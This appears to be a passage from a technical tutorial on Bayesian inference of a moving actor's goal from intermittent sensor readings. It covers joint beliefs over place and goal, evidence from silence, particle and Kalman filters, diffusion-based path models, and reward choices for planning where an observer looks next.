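| Left branch | R | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.015 |
| Right branch | R | 0.350 | 0.95 | 0.3325 | 0.512 |
| **Total** | | **1.000** | | **0.6500** | **1.000** |

Dividing each product by 0.65 gives the last column. Its entries for goal R add up to 0.673, so the observer has learned something about the goal without seeing the actor. Not seeing the actor makes the left branch less likely, and most of the probability in that branch was on goal L.

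The next table shows what the observer would have concluded from each possible first look.

| Place watched | Probability of a detection | Goal R after silence | Goal R after a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left branch | 0.35 | 0.673 | 0.179 |
| Fork | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Right branch | 0.35 | 0.327 | 0.821 |

The same silence favours R, favours L or is neutral, depending on where the sensor was pointing. If the observer recorded the silence but not the direction, and each direction was equally likely, it could at best average over the three, and the goal belief would stay at 0.5. The definition of the joint belief therefore includes the observer's trajectory.

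Watching the fork leaves the probability of each goal at 0.5 because the actor is equally likely to linger there under either goal. It still changes the joint belief, because if the observer doesn't detect the actor there, the probability that the actor is at the fork falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

### A second look

After silence on the left, the observer turns to the right branch. It first predicts the actor's movement, then corrects its belief using whichever reading arrives.

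| Actor's state | Goal | After the first look | Predicted | After a detection on the right | After silence on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | L | 0.146 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.066 |
| Left branch | L | 0.108 | 0.210 | 0.018 | 0.471 |
| Right branch | L | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.041 |
| Fork | R | 0.146 | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.066 |
| Left branch | R | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.067 |
| Right branch | R | 0.512 | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.290 |
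| **All states** | **L** | **0.327** | **0.327** | **0.143** | **0.578** |
| **All states** | **R** | **0.673** | **0.673** | **0.857** | **0.422** |

The totals use unrounded figures, so they can differ slightly from the sums of the entries shown. As expected, the prediction leaves both goal totals unchanged.

A detection raises the probability of goal R to 0.857, which is close to the highest value any sensor could produce in this example. An actor bound for R is seven times as likely to enter the right branch as one bound for L, so even an observer certain that the actor was there would give R a probability of only 7/8, or 0.875. Watching for longer wouldn't raise this limit, because the actor behaves the same way in a branch whatever its goal. A better sensor can remove the remaining doubt about where the actor is, but its goal will still be uncertain because it sometimes takes the wrong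 branch.

Seeing nothing on the right makes L the more likely goal, with probability 0.578. The most probable pair is now an actor in the left branch with goal L, although the observer has already looked there and seen nothing. About half of that pair's probability comes from the possibility that the actor was in the left branch at the first look and went undetected, and the rest from the possibility that it was still at the fork then and has since entered the branch.

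The order of the observations matters because the actor moves. If the observer had watched the right branch first and the left second, seeing nothing both times would have favoured R by 0.578. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes slot machines with fixed payout rates, so a player can reorder the rounds there without changing the conclusion.

### Why separate beliefs about place and goal fail

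Suppose the observer in the fork example had kept two separate lists, one for the actor's place and one for its goal. After the first look, the place list would be fork 0.292, left branch 0.123 and right branch 0.585, and the goal list would be L 0.327 and R 0.673. These numbers are correct, but to continue, the observer has to rebuild a table of place-goal pairs. With only the two lists, it can do no better than multiply them, as though place and goal were independent.

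Using the same actor model and the same sensor, it then reaches different conclusions from the second look.

| Reading on the right | Goal R from the joint belief | Goal R from separate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.857 | 0.721 |
| Silence | 0.422 | 0.601 |

With the separate lists, the observer is less confident than it should be after a detection, but it favours the wrong goal when it detects nothing.

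The separate lists omit how the actor's probable position depends on its goal. In the joint belief, the probability that the actor is already in the right branch is 0.76 if its goal is R and 0.22 if its goal is L. The separate lists give 0.585 in both cases. A detection on the right is therefore about 2.9 times as probable under R as under L with the joint belief, but only about 1.3 times with the separate lists. The ratio is still above 1 with the separate lists because the actor may leave the fork during the second step, and in the actor model its direction depends on its goal.

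A designer can keep the connection by storing the goal belief and a separate distribution over places for each goal. This is the joint belief in another form, since

$$j_t(s, g) = b_t(g)\; P(s_t = s \mid g, o_0, \dots, o_t;\ u_0, \dots, u_t)$$

The observer then runs one filter per goal and compares how well they predict each reading. Just before the second look, the probability of a detection is 0.73 under the filter for goal R and 0.25 under the filter for goal L. Multiplying these by the current goal probabilities, 0.673 for R and 0.327 for L, and rescaling again gives a probability of 0.857 for goal R.

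When the observer has just seen exactly where the actor is, keeping separate beliefs about the actor's location and goal loses no information, because the location is the same under every goal. The loss grows while the actor is out of sight, as the places it could be under each goal spread apart. Separate beliefs can therefore be enough for a method that watches the actor continuously, but an observer that sees the actor only occasionally needs a joint belief.

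### How much silence is worth

For a single place, the effect of silence depends on three numbers: the probability $p$ that the actor was there, the probability $d$ that the sensor detects an actor that is there, and the probability $f$ of a false alarm. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the probability that a target is present after a negative reading as

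$$\frac{(1-d)\,p}{(1-d)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

For the left branch in the fork example, $p = 0.4$, $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, so the probability after silence is 0.123, as in the list of places above. Silence divides the odds that the actor is in the watched place by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, whereas a detection multiplies them by 0.8/0.05, or 16. With this sensor, a detection is stronger evidence than silence, and a detection followed by a silent reading leaves the odds at more than three times their starting value. Silence would be the stronger evidence if the sensor detected every actor in view but often gave false alarms, because silence would then rule out the watched place, while a detection would raise the odds only slightly.

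Silence is usually weak evidence, but an observer that updated only on detections would become biased toward whichever side it watched. Before the first look to the left, goal L has a probability of 0.5. A detection, which has probability 0.35, raises it to 0.821. If the observer left its belief at 0.5 after silence, its average belief in L after the look would be 0.61, although only half of all actors head there. When the observer also updates on silence, the average is exactly 0.5.

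LeGrand and Ferrari's *Split Happens!* (2022) makes a similar point about software that tracks moving objects. These programs usually drop an object once it leaves the sensor's field of view. That is reasonable if the sensor covers the whole area of interest, but not if the field of view is much smaller and the sensor must move. The paper's method keeps the object's probability distribution and, when nothing is detected, removes the part inside the field of view. The paper notes that detection may depend on only some of the object's properties, such as position but not speed. An empty view can still change the estimated speed if fast objects would have reached the watched area and slow ones would not. The goal belief in the fork example changes for the same reason.

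Evidence about where the actor is goes out of date as the actor moves, but evidence about its goal stays valid as long as the goal is fixed. Silence on the left lowers the probability of the left branch from 0.4 to 0.123, but by the next step it is back up to 0.24, because an actor at the fork may have gone in. The goal belief stays at 0.673 over the same step.

### Silence from a place the observer could barely see

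The observer should treat not seeing the actor as evidence only to the extent that it had a real chance of seeing it. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) calls this rule "evidence per opportunity". In the paper, a robot looks for an object using recordings of its earlier trips past tables, shelves and other surfaces. Its memory includes how well it could observe each surface on each trip. If it hardly saw a surface and the object did not appear there, the probability that the object is on that surface barely drops.

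Suppose that an actor in the watched place would be in plain view with probability $c$, and that $\Lambda$ is the factor by which a reading would change the odds if the view were certain to be clear. The reading should then change the odds by

$$1 - c + c\Lambda$$

In the fork example, $\Lambda$ for silence is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. If passing carts hide the left branch half the time, the factor is 0.61, and silence there raises the probability of goal R to 0.570 instead of 0.673. If the branch is always hidden, $c$ is zero, so the factor is 1 and the goal belief stays at 0.5.

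Distance has a similar effect. *HEROIC* (2026) describes two robots that search outdoor terrain divided into cells. When a robot looks at a cell and does not detect the target, the system lowers the probability that the target is there. The reduction is smaller when the robot is farther away, because the robots' measured chance of detecting a target declines with range. The system also keeps a list of sites that the robots have inspected and rejected. If a robot can't get within four metres of a site, the system reports the site as unreached and leaves it off the list.

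Repeated looks from the same position need more caution because the correction treats each new reading's errors as independent of earlier ones. Suppose the actor is standing still and has an even chance of being in a certain cell, and a cart hides that cell with probability 0.5. If the cart's presence is independent from one look to the next, five silent readings reduce the probability that the actor is in the cell to 0.08. But if a single cart is either parked there throughout or absent throughout, they reduce it only to 0.33, because the cart is the most likely reason for missing a present actor five times. In that case, an observer that assumes independent errors would wrongly conclude that the cell was almost certainly empty. To avoid this, the designer can add the parked cart to the hidden variables or have the observer look from another side.

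### Silence and missing data

A working sensor that detects nothing still produces a reading. If a camera loses power, it produces no reading, so the observer should predict as usual and skip the correction.

Some gaps are harder to classify. In *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring*, Cantoni, Rauschendorfer and colleagues (2025) studied young cancer patients whose Fitbit wristbands recorded their steps and heart rate. The records have gaps where a patient took the band off, and people may be more likely to wear one when they exercise. The hidden state in their model is the patient's level of activity. They prove that an analyst who wants to ignore the gaps needs two conditions. The usual one is that a gap does not depend on the missing measurement, and the second is that the gap is independent of the hidden state, given the observed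 data. They address this by adding the time of day to the model, assuming that daily routine explains the connection between activity and wearing the band.

No such addition makes silence ignorable for an observer with a moving field of view. Even when the observer knows exactly where it was looking, the chance of silence depends on where the actor was. A camera that switches off every night on a timer meets the condition, because the timer runs the same way wherever the actor is. A tracking tag that the actor can switch off probably doesn't, since the actor may prefer to switch it off in certain places.

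The observer's own moves cancel out of the update only if it has already counted the readings that led to them, so losing a reading can also undo the cancellation. Suppose the observer in the fork example watches the left branch first and turns right only if the left is silent. It then gets a detection on the right, but a disk fault has wiped the first reading from its log, and would have done so whatever the reading was. Applying Bayes' rule to the second reading alone gives goal R a probability of 0.829. The correct value is 0.857, because the observer's turn to the right shows that the left was silent. If the observer had chosen its second direction by tossing a coin, the direction would give no information about the lost reading, and 0.829 would be correct for the same log. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a similar counterexample, in which a player keeps only some of the rounds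 and the correct belief can then depend on the strategy that produced them.

Evidence of absence can also come from outside the sensor. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, each trial ends when the actor reaches its goal, so an observer that knows the trial is still running can rule out every pair in which the actor is on its goal. The correction above can't express this because it assumes that a reading depends on the actor's state and not on its goal. Whether the trial continues depends on both, since an actor on the green cell ends the trial if its goal is green but walks on if its goal is purple. The observer can instead set the probabilities of the ruled-out pairs to zero before it rescales the table. Lepers and colleagues build similar knowledge into their model by assuming that the observer can always tell whether the actor has finished, though not necessarily which goal it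 has reached.

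## Large and continuous state spaces

In a small discrete world, the observer can compute the update exactly. In the 20-by-20 grid of Zhang and colleagues, the joint belief has 4,800 entries. The actor has four possible actions, so each entry passes probability to at most four others. Prediction therefore takes up to 19,200 multiplications, and the correction takes another 4,800. Predicting with moves from every state to every other would take 7.7 million multiplications, nearly all of them by zero.

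The table becomes impractical when the actor's state has many dimensions. Anschel and Keren use five numbers to describe a moving actor. If each number has 20 possible values, there are 3.2 million states per goal, and if each has 100, there are 10 billion. In a space 10 metres wide, 20 values give cells half a metre across, which is coarse for predicting how a person will walk.

Erol, Li and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Extended Parameter Filter* that exact filtering is feasible only in special cases. One is the discrete hidden Markov model, which includes the grid. The other is a model in which all relationships are linear and all errors are Gaussian (they follow a bell-shaped distribution). For most other problems, the observer needs an approximation.

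### Particle filters and lost goals

A particle filter replaces the table with a list of weighted guesses, called particles. Each particle is one possible state of the actor paired with one goal. At each step, the program moves every particle by drawing an action from the actor model for that particle's goal. It then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the actual reading if the actor were in the particle's new state. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles that have it.

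After a few steps, a few particles usually have most of the weight. The program then resamples by drawing a new list of particles from the old one, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, and gives the new particles equal weights. Heavy particles are likely to appear several times in the new list, and light ones are likely to disappear.

This method works with almost any sensor model, because the program only has to evaluate the probability of the reading at each particle's state. If a camera never misses an actor in view, an empty picture sets the weight of every particle in view to zero, whatever the shape of the view. However, LeGrand and Ferrari point out that particle filters need many particles to use such evidence, which takes a lot of computation.

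When the goal never changes, particles can move to new states but not to new goals. If resampling removes the last particle with a certain goal, that goal's probability is zero from then on. Erol and colleagues describe the same failure for any fixed quantity, because the program draws its values only at the start and repeated resampling eventually removes all but one. *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models*, a 2014 review, says that many practitioners seem to have overlooked this problem.

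Suppose an actor heading for the purple goal makes three moves around an obstacle that the observer doesn't know about, and each is also the best move for reaching the green goal. Under the epsilon-greedy rule with four actions and $\epsilon = 0.2$, each move multiplies the odds of green over purple by 17. If the observer keeps an exact table of probabilities, the probability of purple falls from 0.5 to 0.0002, and three equally clear moves towards purple bring it back to 0.5. A particle filter that starts with 500 particles for each goal and resamples after each sighting will lose all its purple particles about nine times in ten, and no later evidence can then restore that goal.

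A particle filter can also lose a goal without any evidence against it. If 100 particles are evenly divided between two goals and every reading is equally probable under both, resampling by independent random draws eliminates one goal after about 140 rounds on average. Resampling only when the weights are very uneven makes this less likely.

One remedy is to let particles switch goals occasionally. This assumes that the actor may change its mind, so the belief about its goal becomes less certain while the actor is out of sight. For a continuous quantity, the program can add a little random noise after each resampling, but *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) warns that the noise can accumulate and greatly exaggerate the uncertainty.

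Another remedy is to draw each particle's goal afresh at every step. Given the path that the particle has followed, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

$$P(g \mid s_0, \dots, s_t) \propto P(g \mid s_0) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, g)$$

With three goals, the program needs only three running products per particle. Erol and colleagues trace this approach to Storvik (2002) and say it helps because the value drawn at each step does not depend on the values drawn earlier. In the example with the obstacle, the product for purple would shrink and later recover. But resampling copies paths as well as goals, so eventually all the particles may share the same early history. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* therefore concludes that redrawing fixed quantities from the particles' paths reduces the problem without removing it.

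### One filter per goal

If the list of goals is short, the program can run a separate particle filter for each one. With $N$ equally weighted particles per goal, the goal belief becomes

$$b_t(g) \propto b_{t-1}(g)\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(o_t \mid s_t^{(g,i)}, u_t)$$

where $s_t^{(g,i)}$ is the state of particle $i$ in the filter for goal $g$, after it has moved but before resampling. Resampling now takes place only among particles with the same goal, so it cannot eliminate a goal. The drawback is that the program spends as much effort on improbable goals as on probable ones. Anschel and Keren used filters of this kind as a comparison method, and the time per update rose from 0.85 milliseconds with two goals to 1.69 with four.

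The program can still wrongly rule out a goal if the sensor is very precise. Suppose the camera reports the actor's exact position and none of green's particles is there. The average for green is then zero, even though an actor heading for green could have reached that position. The program can avoid this by averaging each particle's probability of stepping to the reported position, instead of moving the particles first and checking whether any landed there.

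Random errors in these averages also carry over into the goal belief, and they grow with the number of dimensions. *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (2025) describes an example in which the state and the reading both have $n$ dimensions. To limit the error in the log of the reading's probability, the number of particles has to grow exponentially with $n$. An ensemble Kalman filter, which shifts its samples towards each reading instead of reweighting them, needs a number of samples that grows only in proportion to $n$. The difference matters more for a robot arm with many joints than for a person crossing a room.

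### Gaussian beliefs and empty views

A Kalman filter describes the belief about the actor's state by a single Gaussian distribution. It stores the mean and the covariance, which records how uncertain each quantity is and how the errors are related. If the motion is linear and all the errors are Gaussian, the belief remains Gaussian after every update, so the filter is exact. In one dimension, suppose the predicted position has mean $m$ and variance $P$, and the sensor's reading $z$ has error variance $R$. The corrected mean is

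$$m + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z - m)$$

If the prediction is 10 metres, the reading is 13 metres and both variances are 4, the new mean is 11.5 metres and the new variance is 2. The observer can run one of these filters for each goal, as with particles.

An empty view from a perfect camera doesn't fit this scheme, because the distribution that remains is no longer Gaussian. LeGrand and Ferrari approximate it by splitting the original Gaussian into several narrower ones. They keep splitting any piece that overlaps the edge of the view, one direction at a time, until the pieces near the edge are small enough. Then they delete every piece whose centre is in view.

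Suppose the actor's position along a corridor has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the camera sees everything beyond 1. The true probability that the actor is in view is 0.159. Without splitting, the only centre is out of view, so the program would treat an empty picture as no evidence. A four-piece split that LeGrand and Ferrari give as an example puts a probability of 0.108 in view, and splitting each piece once more raises this to 0.138. *The Role of Bounded Fields-of-View and Negative Information in Finite Set Statistics* (2020), which demonstrates the same approach on three empty views in a row, notes that every split adds a small error. With enough splits the error could dominate, but in the authors' experience the procedure ends well before then.

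Without splitting, the belief about the goal can be badly wrong. Suppose the distribution above is the prediction for green, and the prediction for purple has its centre in view and gives the agent a 0.8 probability of being seen. An empty picture then has probability 0.841 under green and 0.2 under purple, so it should multiply the odds on green by 4.2. A program that checks only whether each centre is in view would rule purple out.

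### Sampling the goal and calculating the motion

A program can also use particles for some hidden quantities and Kalman filters for the rest. Let $\theta$ stand for the quantities that, once known, make the remaining problem linear and Gaussian. The joint distribution then splits into two factors:

$$P(s_t, \theta \mid o_0, \dots, o_t) = P(\theta \mid o_0, \dots, o_t)\;P(s_t \mid \theta, o_0, \dots, o_t)$$

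The program represents the first factor with particles and calculates the second with one Kalman filter per particle. This technique, called Rao-Blackwellisation, makes the estimates less noisy because the particles no longer have to cover all the actor's possible states. If $\theta$ is a goal from a list, the same factorisation lets the observer run one filter per goal.

Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, use it for a goal that can be anywhere in a continuous space. Each particle contains a goal location $x_g$, a goal radius $r$ and an arrival time $T$. They assume that the actor's velocity is $-\lambda(x - x_g)$ plus a disturbance no larger than $\bar d$, where $x$ is the actor's position. If $\lambda = 0.4$ per second, an actor 10 metres from its goal moves at 4 metres per second, and it slows to 0.4 by the time it is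 1 metre away. The rate depends on the goal:

$$\lambda = \max\left(\frac{2\bar d}{r},\; \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{2R}{r}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the radius of the whole workspace. Wang and colleagues prove that an actor moving at this rate will reach the goal region by time $T$ and stay there.

If the first term in the maximum is larger, the arrival time has no effect on the modelled motion, so the observer cannot learn it from the actor's movement. The observer's estimate can then only reflect the range of times from which the program drew the particles. With their disturbance bound of 0.2 and a goal radius of 1 metre, the first term is 0.4. For an arrival time of 20 seconds, the second term would exceed this only in a workspace with a radius larger than about 1,500 metres.

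At each observation, the program predicts the actor's position for each particle, corrects the prediction with a Kalman filter and updates the particle's weight. As written, the weight formula compares the reading with the corrected position, which the reading has already influenced. Under the factorisation, it should compare the reading with the prediction, allowing for the uncertainty in both. In the earlier example, with a prediction of 10 metres and a reading of 13, the published formula halves the mismatch penalty in the log weight. The program would therefore distinguish between goals more slowly than the evidence allows.

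Wang and colleagues decide when to resample using the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of particle $i$. This equals the number of particles if they all have the same weight, and 1 if a single particle has all the weight. When it falls below a threshold, the program copies the heaviest particles in proportion to their weights and fills any remaining places with particles that have new random goals, so a lost goal can return. However, a new particle gets the same weight as the others even if earlier observations counted against its goal, so the result is no longer an exact application of Bayes' rule.

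The authors tested the method in 100 simulated trials with 1,200 particles. Each actor moved across a plane towards a goal at least 10 metres from its start. The program took an average of 3.3 seconds to reach and maintain a set level of agreement with the true goal. At the end of a trial, the average error was about 0.23 metres for the goal's location, 0.27 metres for its radius and 0.73 seconds for the arrival time. Using only the most heavily weighted particles gave slightly better estimates than using all of them, but the differences were tiny compared with the variation between trials. The simulated actors moved according to the equation that the program assumed, so the results don't show how it would perform with people, who have to walk around obstacles such as furniture.

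The sensor in this method reports the actor's position with Gaussian error at every step. Wang and colleagues leave other kinds of observation to future work. To learn from a view that doesn't contain the actor, the program would have to reduce each particle's weight according to how much of its Gaussian was in view, and then cut or split that Gaussian.

### Tracking an object whose goal can change

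Liang, Ahmad and Godsill (2023), in *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition*, track objects such as drones that may head for several waypoints in turn. They model the current goal as a virtual leader, an invisible point that attracts the object. Along one axis, with position $x$, velocity $v$ and goal $r$, the velocity changes by

$$dv = \eta\,(r - x)\,dt - \rho\,v\,dt + \sigma\,dB$$

The first term pulls the object towards its goal, more strongly the farther away it is. The second is drag, and the third is random disturbance. Suppose $\eta = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.2$, with distances in metres and times in seconds. For a drone flying at 5 metres per second towards a goal 100 metres ahead, the pull and drag are both 1, so it keeps its speed. At 50 metres from the goal, the pull is 0.5, and the drone slows down.

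An observer can use the same equation in reverse. A drone that holds a steady 5 metres per second probably has a goal about 100 metres ahead. An observer that assumed $\eta = 0.02$ would have placed the goal at 50 metres. Liang and colleagues report that their results don't depend much on fine-tuning most parameters, but that those governing the pull towards the goal may need some adjustment.

In the baseline model, the goal drifts continuously and at random. The model is linear and Gaussian, so one Kalman filter can estimate the position, velocity and goal together, although its distribution over the goal can have only one peak. In the piecewise-constant model, the goal stays fixed and then jumps at random times, as when a drone reaches one waypoint and sets off for the next. If the jump times were known, a Kalman filter would again be exact. Each particle therefore contains only jump times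 and uses its own Kalman filter to estimate the position, velocity and goal.

Wang and colleagues' particles each contain a specific goal, so resampling can leave only a few possible goals. In Liang and colleagues' method, each particle instead has a Gaussian distribution of goals. The program can also calculate the probability that the goal is within a region, such as an airfield, by adding up the part of each weighted Gaussian that lies inside it.

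They simulated 100 ordinary tracks and 100 with sudden manoeuvres, each with three to five waypoints and a standard error of 15 metres in the position readings. The table shows the average error in the estimated destination.

| Model | Ordinary tracks | Tracks with sudden manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting goal (baseline) | 19.3 m | 27.0 m |
| Goal that jumps | 14.1 m | 20.1 m |
| Goal that jumps and drifts | 14.8 m | 20.2 m |
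| Drifting goal, object that can manoeuvre suddenly | 23.9 m | 25.5 m |
| Goal that jumps, with the jump times given | 12.9 m | Not reported |
| Candidate list containing the true waypoints | 12.1 m | Not reported |

Modelling the goal as fixed between jumps helped a lot, and knowing the exact jump times helped only a little more. The most accurate version had a list of the true waypoints, plus a "none of these" option, but someone guarding an airport against an unknown drone would rarely have such a list. On the tracks with sudden manoeuvres, the model designed for them estimated the object's position best, with an error of 2.2 metres compared with 2.6 for the jumping-goal model. But it was worse at finding the destination, so a better model of the motion doesn't guarantee a better belief about the goal.

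Liang and colleagues also used radar recordings of a small drone surveying an area near the port of Antwerp. Over four tracks, the average position error was 13.4 metres for an ordinary Kalman filter without a goal, 12.9 with a drifting goal and 12.6 with a jumping goal. The radar's own software had already filtered the data, which limited the possible improvement. In another test, they marked out an imaginary protected area near the radar. The probability the program assigned to one object heading there rose above 50% as much as 20 to 30 seconds before the object entered, and the program correctly classified a second object as no threat. Two objects are too few to show how often the method would raise false alarms.

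Their program assumes a sensor whose readings are a linear function of the object's state plus Gaussian error. Readings can arrive at irregular times because the equations of motion are continuous. They note that the models also work with other kinds of sensor, but the Kalman filters inside the particles are exact only if the readings are linear and Gaussian.

### WoRD: learning paths to each goal

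The equations in the last two methods pull the actor straight towards its goal, even if a wall is in the way. Anschel and Keren's WoRD method learns from recorded paths how actors move. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from examples. Applying the network repeatedly to pure noise produces a new example, in this case a complete path of 100 points to a given goal. The network takes the goal's coordinates as an input, so the observer can change the list of goals without retraining it.

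Anschel and Keren train the network in two stages. It first learns paths to goals without observations, then learns to use noisy observations of the first 30% to 90% of a path. They separate the stages because a network trained on both at once can learn to copy the observations instead of learning how actors move.

During recognition, the program runs a separate denoising chain, a series of progressively cleaner paths, for each goal. When a new observation arrives, it carries out four steps for every goal:

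1. It adds noise to the path stored after the previous observation, enough to require 20 denoising steps instead of the 100 needed from pure noise.
2. It removes the noise with the network. At each denoising step, it also shifts the path in the direction that makes the observations so far more probable.
3. It calculates how well the finished paths fit all the observations, and uses Bayes' rule to update the goal belief.
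4. It stores the path as the starting point for the next observation.

By default the program generates 50 paths per goal in the second step. In the third, it estimates the probability of the observations $z_1, \dots, z_k$ under goal $g$ by averaging over these paths:

$$\hat P(z_1, \dots, z_k \mid g) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} P(z_1, \dots, z_k \mid \text{path}_i)$$

where $S$ is the number of paths. The program keeps a chain for every goal, however improbable, so a goal can recover after misleading evidence.

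This average is a valid estimate only if the paths come from the learned model without guidance. Suppose 80% of actors bound for green pass to the left of an obstacle, compared with 10% of those bound for purple. If the observer sees the actor on the left, the odds on green should rise eightfold. But if guidance moved every path for both goals to the left, the paths would fit the observations equally well and the odds wouldn't change. In practice, it is harder to guide a path into a shape that is unlikely under the learned model, so purple's paths should fit less well, but the ratio won't necessarily be eight. Unguided paths would avoid this bias, but few of them would match a long series of observations.

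Reusing the stored path makes WoRD about 16 times as fast as a comparison method that starts from noise at every update. On a graphics processor, an update took 6.8 milliseconds with two goals and 12.2 with four, about seven or eight times as long as the particle filters took. Anschel and Keren's simulations allow 10 milliseconds between observations, so WoRD was slightly too slow to keep up with four goals, though they had not optimised their code for speed. But WoRD was the most accurate method on their recordings of real pedestrians and vehicles, identifying the right goal at 66% of time steps for pedestrians and 71% for vehicles.

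WoRD needs a sensor model with a gradient, since it uses the gradient to determine which way to shift each path. A field of view with hard edges doesn't provide one, because the probability of "not seen" changes only at the edge. A small shift usually makes no difference, so WoRD can't determine which way to move a path that wrongly crosses the view. Obstacles that block part of the view add more such edges. Anschel and Keren say that sensors with hard edges require a smoothed substitute, but they did not test one. Like Wang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, they tested their method with regular position readings, not with an actor that is out of sight most of the time.

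A designer could smooth the edge by setting the probability of "not seen" to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{d/w}}$$

where $d$ is the actor's distance inside the edge of the view, negative if it is outside, and $w$ controls the width of the transition. With $w$ at half a metre, an actor one metre inside the view would have a 12% chance of going unseen, even if the real camera never misses. Reducing $w$ makes the model more accurate but the shifts more abrupt. Only the second of the four steps needs a gradient, so the designer could use the smooth edge there and the true edge when updating the goal belief in the third. Any path that still crossed the view would then have a probability of zero, and the program would need enough paths per goal for some to avoid it.

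## Deciding where the observer should go next

The observer can use the joint belief to plan its movements as well as to estimate the goal. For any position it could reach, it can calculate how likely each reading would be and what it would conclude from that reading. To choose between positions, it needs a way to score those conclusions.

### A reward for recognising an unknown goal

A natural reward is $b_t(g^*)$, the probability that the observer gives to the true goal. The observer can't calculate this because it doesn't know which goal is the true one. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the expected value. According to the observer's own belief, each goal $g$ is the true one with probability $b_t(g)$, and the reward would then be $b_t(g)$. Multiplying the two and adding over the goals gives

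$$R(j_t) = \sum_g b_t(g)^2 = \sum_g \Big(\sum_s j_t(s,g)\Big)^2$$

With two goals, this reward is 0.5 if they are equally likely and 1 if the observer is certain. (The published formula omits the outer sum in the last expression.)

The table shows the first step of the fork example, where the observer can watch the fork or one of the two branches.

| Place watched | Reading | Probability of reading | Goal L | Goal R | Sum of squares |
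|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left branch | Detection | 0.35 | 0.821 | 0.179 | 0.707 |
| Left branch | Silence | 0.65 | 0.327 | 0.673 | 0.560 |
| Fork | Detection | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Fork | Silence | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The expected reward for watching the left branch is 0.35 × 0.707 + 0.65 × 0.560 = 0.611. By symmetry, the expected reward for watching the right branch is the same. Watching the fork gives exactly 0.5, the same as not looking at all.

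### Sum of squares or entropy

In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the hidden state and the action, so it can't directly reward the observer for being better informed. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) lets the reward depend on the belief instead. One reward it proposes is the distance between the current belief and the uniform belief. With $n$ goals, the sum of the squared goal probabilities equals the square of this distance plus $1/n$, so the two rewards always rank beliefs in the same order.

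Another of their suggestions was negative entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, here in bits:

$$H(b) = -\sum_g b(g)\log_2 b(g)$$

In the fork example, the entropy of the goal belief starts at 1 bit. Watching a branch lowers it to 0.83 on average, while watching the fork leaves it at 1, so an observer minimising entropy would also watch a branch. Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, interpret negative entropy as the expected logarithm of the observer's accuracy. The two rewards are therefore closely related, since one averages the probability given to the truth and the other averages the logarithm of that probability.

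The sum of squared probabilities and entropy can disagree when there are more than two goals. Suppose three goals are equally likely and the observer can choose between two looks. The first always rules out a wrong goal and leaves the other two at 0.5 each. The second raises one goal to 0.7 and leaves the other two at 0.15 each. The second look scores better on the sum of squares, where higher is better (0.535 against 0.5), but the first scores better on entropy, where lower is better (1 bit against 1.18 bits). An observer that has to name one goal would do better with the second look, since it would be right 70% of the time instead of 50%. The first look is more useful if a wrong answer about the goal it rules out would have very serious consequences.

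Both rewards are convex, so confident beliefs score higher than uncertain ones. The possible beliefs after a look average out to the belief before it, so with a convex reward, a look cannot lower the expected reward for a fixed goal. Beyond that, theory gives little guidance about which reward to use. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) describes the choice as heuristic and specific to the environment.

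The designer also has to decide which uncertainty the observer should reduce. Watching the fork gives no information about the goal, but it lowers the entropy of the actor's position by 0.35 bits on average. Watching the left branch lowers it by 0.47 bits. Zhang and colleagues add a term for the entropy of the actor's state to their reward. This can help an observer that has lost the actor, since the observer has to find the actor before it can learn much about the goal. But if the term has too much weight, the observer may spend its time locating the actor in places where it learns nothing about the goal.

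### Looking several moves ahead

An informative position may be several moves away, so the observer also needs to value positions that will help it later. Let $V(j,u)$ be the total reward it can expect from joint belief $j$ and its own state $u$. Zhang and colleagues define this value recursively:

$$V(j,u) = R(j) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{u'} P(u' \mid u,a) \sum_{o} P(o \mid u',j)\; V\big(h(j,u',o),\,u'\big)$$

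For each action $a$, the observer considers the states $u'$ it might reach and the readings $o$ it might receive there. The function $h$ is the belief update, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight. The probability of each reading is the denominator in the correction step, calculated for the state $u'$. The value depends on $u$ because two observers with the same belief may be at different distances from a useful view. It also depends on the whole joint belief because the goal belief alone isn't enough to determine where to look.

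Suppose the observer in the fork example starts facing a wall. It can turn from the wall to the fork in one step, and from the fork to either branch in another. At the first step, facing the wall and facing the fork both have an expected reward of 0.5, so an observer that looks only one step ahead has no reason to turn. If it does turn to the fork, it can watch the left branch at the second step, with an expected reward of 0.651. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted expected reward over the two steps is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.651, or 1.09. If the observer keeps facing the wall at the first step, it can turn only as far as the fork at the second, and the total is 0.95.

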